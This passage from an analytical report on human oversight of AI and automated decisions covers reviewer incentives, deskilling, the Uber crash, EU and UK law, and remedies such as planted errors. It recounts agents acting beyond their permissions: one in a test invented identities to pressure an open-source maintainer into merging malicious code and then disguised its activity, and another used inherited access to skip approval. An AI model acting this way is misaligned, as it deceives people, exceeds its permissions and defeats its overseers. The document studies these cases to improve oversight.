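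Her employer's reaction matters as well. Let q be her estimate of the probability that the machine is wrong, B the credit she gets for catching a real error, and C the blame she gets for a needless delay. If she considers only her own interests, she will object when

q × B > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently q > C / (B + C).

If a delay brings the reviewer nine times as much blame as catching an error brings her credit, she has to be more than 90 percent sure that the system is wrong before she objects. If nobody at the bank ever learns about the errors she catches, she gets no credit and never objects. The customer has no say in this calculation, although he suffers most of the harm from a wrong refusal.

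This officer can still click "override", so "cannot" may seem the wrong word. Sterz and colleagues distinguish an option that does not exist from a real one that is unattractive, and many people do act against their interests when enough is at stake, as we expect them to. But pressure varies in strength, and pressure that a confident senior officer would ignore can decide the matter for a trainee on probation. Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient independence among failures of the workflow and a lack of courage among failures of the person. An employer that wants to know which it is dealing with could remove the target for a month and see whether objections increase.

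An organisation can also give people the authority to refuse a change but let software bypass them. Amazon required two people to approve any change to the systems its customers use. According to Wang and colleagues, the Kiro agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it make a change without approval from the people who had the authority to refuse it.

### Skills that fade or never form

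A person may also have the time, information and authority to take back control and still fail to do so. The Straits Times column mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of people at the wheel of a semi-autonomous car let it drive straight into an object on the road, even though they could have prevented the crash.

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people would lose skills they stopped practising. The best-known evidence for this from medical AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma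 in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies from the three months before their centre introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those from the three months after.

That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000, although the confidence interval runs from 16 to 105. The doctors were not assigned at random to use AI, the two periods fell at different times of year, and the patients may have differed. The review found no other study that directly measured whether clinicians' unaided performance declines after they have used AI.

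Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since found no such loss in a larger trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

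The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer, which makes it the better test in that respect. But it does not rule out a smaller effect, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of roughly five percentage points. The AI had made no significant difference to these doctors' results while they used it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose a skill. It did help the seven inexperienced doctors, who found such polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before they had the AI and 39.5 percent with it. After the AI was removed, they did no better than before they had it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

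The two studies make loss of skill a real possibility, but they do not establish it. Both followed doctors for less than four years. Mitchell and colleagues are more worried about people who learn a job with AI from the start, because these people may never acquire the knowledge they would need to step in. A trial that takes AI away from doctors who trained without it cannot test for this. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

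### A reviewer who said no

People do catch serious failures. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an example that began during one of the institute's own tests.

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as was usual in such tests. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

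In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It then invented several identities to press one maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

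The maintainer had nearly everything that was missing in the earlier incidents. The proposed change could do nothing until the maintainer accepted it, so there was no time pressure. The maintainer could read the code and knew enough to recognise it as dangerous. The invented contributors could argue and complain, but they could not overrule the maintainer or cut anyone's pay. If the project had accepted changes automatically unless somebody objected within an hour, the same skilled maintainer might have been asleep and missed the chance to object.

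Refusing an agent once also may not stop its next attempt. The agent considered continuing under a new identity. If a maintainer had a 90 percent chance of rejecting each disguised attempt, and the attempts were independent, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts would get through. In practice, a maintainer who has caught one attempt will probably be more suspicious of the next, but an agent can move on to another project. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

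The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the people running the test did not learn of it until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They then stopped every run within an hour. They could have done so from the start, but for three days they did not know they should.

AISI says its own choices made the behaviour more likely. It had given the agents open internet access, and an error in some of the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. It is also unclear how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed about two months later, with tighter limits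 on internet access and monitoring of each test as it runs. Before these changes, one of the last safeguards was a maintainer who did not work for AISI, had not agreed to oversee its agents, and did not know a test was under way.

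## Who is responsible when oversight fails

If that maintainer had accepted the malicious code, many people would have blamed the maintainer for approving it, even though AISI had built the test and given the agents internet access. Others might have blamed nobody, since AISI never asked for an attack on the project and the agent had deceived the maintainer. Researchers have named both mistakes.

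### Too much blame and too little

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person blamed for a failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the machine and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues add that blaming a person can keep a faulty system in use. Once a bank has disciplined the officer, it may see no need to examine the model.

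*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the opposite problem, in which nobody answers for the harm. We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could predict and control it. But a machine that learns may do something that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either.

Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties a person has accepted, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome. Suppose a bank makes its loan officer answerable for every refusal but only lets her hold back refusal letters. She has full role responsibility for a wrong refusal but little causal responsibility. If the bank assigns blame by role alone, she becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she had little influence over.

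One event can involve both mistakes. If the bank blames the officer entirely for a harm that others mostly caused, those others don't answer for their part. But this is not a responsibility gap in the strict sense, which exists only when no one can fairly be held responsible. If the head of lending set a quota knowing that officers would miss errors, he is responsible, even though the bank has not pursued him.

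### After the Uber crash

Criminal liability for the Uber crash fell on the operator, as Chiodo and colleagues say, but the civil outcome differed from their account. Uber settled with the victim's family eleven days after the crash. Vanian (2018) reports in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* that the family's lawyer did not reveal the terms.

The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another Arizona county to decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and gave no reasons. The case against the operator went back to the first office, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime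 of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber reached a private settlement, and Arizona's governor barred it from continuing its tests in the state. But a settlement is not an admission of fault, and no criminal court weighed the company's share of the blame against the operator's.

At the sentencing, the prosecutor said the operator's only job was to watch the road. Her lawyer said Uber had made a crash inevitable by removing the second employee from the car. Negligent homicide required a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. In an earlier filing, *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers Kratter and Morrison argued that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare her with the driver of an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with someone whose job was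 to monitor a self-driving one.

This document was partisan, but research on vigilance and complacency supports its main point. A reasonable person who watches a reliable machine for hours will pay less attention than one who is driving. The argument doesn't excuse everything, because an employee who spends a third of the trip looking down at a phone is more at fault than one whose mind wanders. Prosecutors said she was looking at a television show, while her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber's share of the blame would be larger.

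The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by her personal phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's safety failings among the contributing causes. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* quotes the board's chairman, who called the actions of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem". The board investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and its findings do not assign legal fault.

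The operator was only partly a moral crumple zone. She had more control than the term suggests, because she could have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road. But she had no control over the delayed braking, the late alert or the decision to send her out alone, and she was the only one who faced criminal charges. There was hardly a responsibility gap, because investigators could identify the company's bad decisions, which its own engineers and managers had made. But those decisions never counted against the company in a criminal trial.

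### Feeling responsible without control

People in the loop may also misjudge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each situation offered six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI aid greyed out actions it rated unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

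People with only one available action felt less morally responsible for a crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to causing it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from each other. Although people with one option felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the aid's developer significantly more responsible.

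The participants were lay people watching videos, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how much blame they deserved. The two can differ. In the last situation before the questionnaire, every action led to a crash in every group. Participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one, although they had no more power to prevent that crash.

A company could exploit this by adding useless buttons to the officer's screen, so that she accepts blame for results she cannot change. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. In their experiment, the aid made people's decisions more accurate only when it left them a single option, and so nothing to decide.

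### Does a clearer process blur responsibility?

The officer in an involved interaction has many real choices, which creates a different problem. Chiodo and colleagues argue from four premises that responsibility is harder to assign in set-ups that are easier to explain.

1. Each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, so a process with more of them is easier to explain.
2. Each answer changes what the machine does next, and each question changes how the person sees the case.
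3. After many exchanges, it may therefore be impossible to isolate what any one answer contributed to the result, even with a full record.
4. To assign responsibility, we have to isolate those contributions.

They call the resulting trade-off unavoidable. They argue that when a person makes only one decision, at the end, the person's effect is clear but the machine's work stays hidden.

The first premise holds only if the machine's questions reflect how it works, and AI agents' questions may not. The second is plausible, but the third understates how useful a good record can be. Suppose a loan officer answers ten yes-or-no questions about a loan, and the bank keeps her answers and the exact version of the program. An investigator can rerun the program with only the tenth answer changed and see whether the decision changes.

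The effect of changing the first answer is harder to determine, because the program might then have asked nine questions that the officer never saw. Her answers to those could have combined in 512 ways, and nobody knows which she would have given. The investigator can ask her, but knowing how the case turned out may influence her reply. Good records are therefore more useful for determining the effect of late answers than early ones. But if every plausible continuation ends in the same refusal, her first answer probably made no difference. That may be enough for a civil court, which usually needs to know only what is more likely than not.

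Sometimes two mistakes overlap. Suppose the program refuses anyone who fails either an income check or an address check. The officer enters the wrong income, the developer's software misreads the address, and the customer fails both. Correcting either mistake alone would have changed nothing. Douer and Meyer describe an existing measure for such cases, which sets a party's responsibility at

1 / (N + 1),

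where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action made the difference. Here N is 1 for both the officer and the developer, so each scores one half. Douer and Meyer consider the measure of little use for designing systems, because it looks back at one known case and leaves out probabilities. But a court also looks back at one known case. Their own ResQu score is less help to a court, because it gives a person's average share across many decisions.

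The fourth premise depends on the law. If the bank must compensate customers for every wrongful decision made in its name, the customer doesn't need to know whether the officer's third answer or the program's fourth question caused the error. Employers in many countries are already liable for their employees' negligence at work. The bank would still need to trace the error to recover money from the developer or discipline the officer fairly.

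Responsibility is also less clear in simple set-ups than the argument assumes. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber car as trivial monitoring, yet the criminal case took more than five years, and the parties still disagreed about blame when it ended. It is easy to see who acted last in a simple set-up, but holding that person responsible for that reason creates moral crumple zones. The trade-off is therefore real for the early answers in a long exchange, but calling it "unavoidable" is too strong, because it varies with the records a company keeps and the rules a court applies.

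### Sharing liability for a risk

Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from British asbestos law when nobody can trace the cause of a failure. Mesothelioma is a deadly cancer that workers can develop after breathing in asbestos. Many victims had worked with asbestos for several employers, and doctors could not establish whose fibres had caused the disease. Under the ordinary rule, a claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrong, so each employer could have pointed to the others and the victim would have received nothing.

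The courts instead held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords divided the damages according to each employer's contribution to that risk. An employer responsible for 30 percent of a worker's exposure might pay 30 percent of the damages. Parliament then changed the rule for mesothelioma in the Compensation Act 2006, which lets victims recover full damages from one employer, who can seek contributions from the others.

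The difference matters if one party cannot pay, so anyone who borrows from the asbestos cases needs to specify which rule they mean. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a customer £10,000, and a court attributes 50 percent of the risk to the developer's biased model, 40 percent to the bank's quota and 10 percent to a careless officer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the customer receives at most £5,000 under the 2006 judgment. Under a rule like Parliament's, the bank would have to pay the full £10,000 and absorb the developer's share.

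The main objection comes from the legal scholar Jonathan Morgan, who criticised the first of these decisions in 2003. According to Chiodo and colleagues, critics object that the judges departed from legal principle and decided on grounds of public policy. The judges thought it unfair to leave sick workers without compensation, so they made employers pay for harm that the employers may not have caused. Chiodo and colleagues reply that there are equally strong policy reasons to stop companies from using the person in the loop as a scapegoat.

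That reply does not address measurement. Employers exposed workers to the same substance, so courts could compare employers by the length of exposure. A biased model, a quota and a tired officer have no common unit, and the 50, 40 and 10 percent in the example are invented. A court would have to estimate the real shares, perhaps from an experiment in which the bank removed the quota and counted the errors again.

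As a useful side effect, the rule would stop a company from defeating a claim by keeping such poor records that nobody can prove what caused the harm. But a company with good records might be able to show that its part of the system had worked properly.

The asbestos rule is about compensation, so it would not have protected the Uber operator from the criminal charge she faced. The victim's family did not need it, because they reached a settlement and investigators could identify what had gone wrong. The rule would be more useful to a customer who was refused as a result of forty exchanges between an officer and a program.

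### What the law requires now

European law regulates automated decisions more directly than it assigns blame for them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

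The leading case on this article concerns SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. A woman the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her her score and described its methods in general terms, but called the details a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

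In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU, the European Union's highest court, rejected that last defence. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in customers' legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

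The court did not find that SCHUFA had violated the GDPR, although Chiodo and colleagues write that it found a violation in SCHUFA's trivial monitoring set-up. It left a German court to determine whether German law authorised the scoring and whether SCHUFA had met the other conditions. It also did not rule on how much a bank employee must do for the bank's own decision to count as human, because the decision it examined was the score. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", a dependence that Verfassungsblog (2023) also points out. The judgment leaves open whether a bank that overrides a fifth of low scores still "draws strongly" on them.

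The judgment establishes that a company cannot always avoid Article 22 by putting another organisation between its software and the customer. That makes it useful against token oversight, though it gives little guidance on what good oversight looks like.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

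These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses, so the duties will not apply to a bank's lending model until December 2027.

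The two European rules also require different things. Baum and Laux point out that lawyers often read Article 22 as requiring that no decision be made without a person, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can correct a system that may run without her. A bank could comply with Article 22 by having an officer decide each case on its merits, and still violate Article 14 if nobody could notice that the model had started to malfunction.

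The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or religion. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so one that an officer approves with a click, without judgment, should still qualify. The UK's data protection regulator expects the person to weigh up and interpret the machine's output before applying it, according to guidance cited by Chiodo and colleagues.

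The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK left the EU. The more permissive British rule may have an unintended advantage, since a bank that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to add a reviewer merely to make the decision look human. The drawback is that the customer may get a human review only after the system has refused her, and only if she asks.

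### Can an oversight rule protect a flawed system?

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can do harm. He distinguishes three kinds: those that restrict solely automated decisions, those that stress human discretion and those that require meaningful human input. All three depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, and the evidence suggests that people often can't. But once a rule requires a human reviewer, an agency can present a controversial algorithm as safe because someone checks it. If the algorithm then harms people, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer.

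Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova that offers some support for the first step of this argument. The study found that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate. This shows how a human check could reassure people without making them safer, although willingness to use an algorithm in a study is not the same as public acceptance of a government system.

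Whether an oversight rule helps depends on what the agency would do without it. If the agency would drop a bad algorithm, the rule makes things worse. If it would run the same algorithm with nobody watching, even a weak check may help some people, which is the best defence of these rules. In Michigan's search for benefit fraud, the findings that a person had reviewed were wrong less than half as often as the automated ones. Green could reply that a system which still accuses so many people wrongly should not be in use, and that human review may have made it look tolerable. Because both points can be true, Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

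Oversight rules also give people rights they can enforce. Article 22 gives people rights against automated decisions, so OQ could challenge SCHUFA's claim that the banks had made the decisions. The European and British rules also place duties on organisations rather than on the individual officer, which should make it harder to blame her alone.

What counts as compliance largely determines whether a rule protects the customer or the flawed system. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch, so a bank could describe its oversight as meaningful or effective without ever testing whether its officers notice a planted error.

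## What better designs can and cannot repair

A bank can measure how many errors its loan officers catch by putting files with known mistakes among the real ones. It counts how many of these files each officer stops, and removes the ones they miss before any letter goes to a customer. This is a good remedy to start with, because without a measured catch rate the bank cannot tell whether any other remedy has worked.

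### Planted errors

At many airports, the software that shows security officers X-ray images of bags occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to test them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images. At many airports, EU rules require an officer who falls below a minimum detection rate to take extra training and pass a test before screening bags again. Because of the planted images, officers also see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

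That rate is far above the 13.6 percent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, but airport officers train for the task and expect planted images. Some of the images are also too easy to spot. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600, they judged 34 percent unrealistic. In one example, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the catch rate for planted images probably overstates the rate for real threats. They still consider the planted-image rate useful for comparing officers, since those who do well on planted images also do better on a separate test.

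The bank would face the same difficulty. Mistyped ages are easy to plant, but an officer who catches 90 percent of them may still miss every customer the model marked down for arriving recently from abroad. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, but the bank knows only the real errors that somebody has already found. It also needs files for which it knows the correct decision, so that it can measure how often officers reject sound recommendations.

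Measuring one officer's catch rate takes time. If she handles 80 files a day and 2 percent contain a planted error, she will see 50 planted errors in about six weeks. If she catches 15 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent. That range is narrow enough to show that she misses most errors, but too wide to rank her against a colleague who caught 18.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a person who misses a planted error should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores. An airport officer, for example, could learn to look for signs that an image is fake instead of looking for a bomb.

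### Fewer requests, with more at stake

An engineer who spends 15 seconds on each of 100 prompts a day could use the same 25 minutes to give five prompts five minutes each. But something has to choose the five, and its mistakes limit what she can achieve:

overall catch rate = share of dangerous actions that reach her × her catch rate for those actions.

If a filter sends 90 percent of the dangerous actions to a human reviewer and she stops 60 percent of those, together they stop 54 percent. If the filter sends her only 20 percent, even a perfect reviewer can stop at most 20 percent.

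The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to decide whether it needs human approval, and relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This saves reviewers' attention, but a good record on harmless tasks is weak evidence about rare dangerous ones, and it also makes people complacent.

Users could instead choose in advance by writing rules. Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and purchases. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond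 what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and referring ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The policy group set four standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" (the assistant requests permission each time) or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

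| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The policy group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action, after adjustment for the order and type of action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan added participants to the policy group late in the study. The gap was 25 points in the initial sample, which had only 16 people in that group. The gap between the policy group and the group with the AI reviewer was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

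The rules gave little protection because participants seldom used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most overreach came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

This does not fully explain why the policy group did worse, since the people who reviewed every action also decided case by case. The policy group approved a larger share of the overreach it was asked about. If that share had been 40 percent, as in the other group, the policy group would have blocked about 61 percent of all overreach and the gap would have disappeared. Its members may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, but Yan did not ask for their reasons, so the experiment cannot show why they were more lenient.

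Stricter rules would have had a drawback too, because they can block necessary actions. "Never" rules blocked 11 of these in categories other than private information. For private information, "never" would have been the best choice because every such action was overreach, but participants could not know this when they set the rule. Some overreach may also have been welcome, since all 31 people in the policy group who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody's real money or data was at risk in the study.

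Results from the group with the AI reviewer suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. The model referred every overreach action to a person, and people still let almost half of them through. These reviewers did no better with ten prompts than other reviewers did with 18, though neither number is large enough to cause much fatigue.

### Actions that can wait or be undone

When harm happens faster than a person can react, a delay might help, but closer attention does not. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A countdown suits only reversible actions because the action goes ahead if the user does nothing.

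Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a more thorough version for files. The agent works normally, but its changes stay in a holding area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that changed and can restore an earlier state.

In 11 test tasks, a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to tidy up code also deleted the documentation. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still have rejected the changes. On 112 ordinary tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it, and needed the user's input 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

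The test projects contained at most 41 lines of code, which made the damage easy to spot. No real users took part, so the three remaining cases show only that a user could have prevented the harm. In one of them, the agent treated it as normal for a script to delete the original source code after copying it elsewhere, and a hurried user might well agree.

A holding area also cannot prevent every kind of harm. A program cannot unread a password, so YoloFS has to ask before the agent opens sensitive files. YoloFS doesn't cover emails or payments. A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem before the delay ends. In the incidents Zhong and colleagues collected where they could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83 percent of users noticed immediately, 10 percent noticed later, and 8 percent remained unaware.

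### Independent information

A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary tends to repeat the machine's mistakes. Asking her to judge first is not enough, because she may give up a correct answer once she sees the machine's, as the heart-sound trial showed. Breast cancer screening uses a stronger arrangement, in which two readers examine each set of X-rays and, if they disagree, another reader or a group decides.

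A second reader finds more cancers. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 screenings, the first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see the first readers' decisions, found another 82, but they also called back 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1.1 million women in England to examine what happens when the second reader can see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. Where the decision was hidden, slightly fewer women were called back overall (3.96 versus 4.16 percent), with no clear difference in the number of cancers found.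 But first readers also called back fewer women where their decisions were hidden from the second reader, which hiding them could not have caused, so part of the difference probably came from the screening centres themselves.

Seeing a colleague's opinion may also do little harm. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) reports that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves, but that higher agreement was not associated with fewer detected cancers. The study covered only 11 readers and could not establish who had looked at the other's opinion, so it could easily have missed an effect. Still, a trainee may learn something from seeing an expert's answer.

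At the bank, a second officer could assess the payslips without seeing the model's score. This takes more staff time, and it fails if both officers and the model rely on the same wrong document.

For AI agents, the reviewer also needs to know how the agent reached its result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's averages were close enough to the right ones to pass the laboratory's test, but it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and the numbers matched by luck. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at the agent's method.

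Reading everything an agent does is seldom practical. Passi and Singh describe another system whose five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They recommend showing selected cues instead. In the laboratory, a researcher could plot the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks, and see within seconds whether something had gone badly wrong. The plot would still look normal if the error were smaller, such as labels that are one video frame late.

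### Rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI to maintain skills. Breaks have good experimental support for simple watching tasks, since Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour's rest. The evidence for regular work without AI is weaker, because the two colonoscopy studies disagree about whether experienced doctors lose skill, and neither tested whether such work prevents the loss.

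Rotation can create a new problem, because the person who takes over may not know what has been happening. The plant operators in Bainbridge's paper came to work early to find out. Practice can also harm customers if the officer makes worse decisions than the model would have. The bank could avoid this by having her assess old applications whose outcomes it knows, as pilots practise emergencies in simulators. But the bank can only rehearse failures that someone has thought of.

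### Who gains from a "yes" and who pays for a "no"

Mitchell and colleagues would have the machine's output reviewed by someone who gains nothing by approving it, which rules out a loan officer who earns a bonus for closing loans. A reviewer with no stake may know less about the case, however. A programmer who wants her agent to finish quickly is a biased judge of its requests, but she knows best what she asked it to do. A company could let her judge whether an action fits the task and have a colleague judge whether it is safe.

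The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the system. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or make it repeat the work, and to give those people time to do so.

The bank officer should decide whether to stop a file by weighing the harm that errors and needless stops do to everyone affected, not the blame or credit she expects for herself. If an error does four times as much harm as a needless stop, she should intervene once she thinks the chance of an error is above 20 percent. An officer who fears blame for delays will wait until she is much surer. Removing the penalty for delays corrects this, but if she is praised for catching errors, she then has reason to stop a file at the slightest doubt. The bank should therefore keep counting needless stops and discuss them with her, without punishing her for those she made in good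 faith.

### Handing routine review to machines

Automated checks do not get bored, and Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Bengio and colleagues argue that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complicated tasks, and they list AI-assisted review as one alternative. Mitchell and colleagues also favour automated checks for anything that requires no judgment, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit. People could then spend their time on questions that require judgment.

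People would still have three jobs, and automation makes each of them difficult.

Users have to set the rules, which Yan's participants mostly avoided doing. A machine may also misapply those rules. Yan separately tested a program that uses an AI model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as deleting or spending. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in that category. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11 percent but increased unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 percent. The program had made the remaining mistakes with high confidence.

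Reviewers also have to handle the exceptions. This leads to the irony Bainbridge described, because a reviewer who sees only hard cases loses the practice she got from easy ones.

Noticing when the checker fails may be the hardest job. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. Random spot checks are a slow way to detect a decline. If one in 1,000 of the actions a checker lets through is dangerous and a person rereads 100 a day, she will come across a dangerous one about every ten days, so it would take her months to notice that the rate had doubled. Testing the checker with planted bad commands is faster. If it normally stops 89 of 100 and now stops only 70, it has clearly got worse, at least on that kind of command.

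The case for automating routine review is strong where the company can test the checker by planting errors and the agent cannot change the checker. It is weaker where nobody can say what a correct decision would be, because then nobody can plant a convincing error.

### Where the recommendations conflict

Chiodo and colleagues address broader proposals to designers and lawmakers. Mitchell and colleagues address theirs to the companies that build AI agents and the organisations that use them, as do Passi and Singh.

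| Question | Chiodo and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Passi and Singh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often should the machine consult a person? | Often, through involved interaction where possible | When a decision needs human judgment | At selected points where she can still change the course |
| What should she see? | Questions that expose the machine's intermediate steps | Related changes in one batch, with prompts to think critically | Cues suited to her task, with a way to trace results back to their source |
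| How should others check the oversight? | Guidelines that distinguish between types of set-up | Planted errors, audits and records of reviewers' behaviour | Rights to inspect the agent's records, and independent reviews |

All three reject adding a person to a finished system and expecting her to make it safe. They call for tasks that match her abilities, and they oppose blaming her for other people's design decisions.

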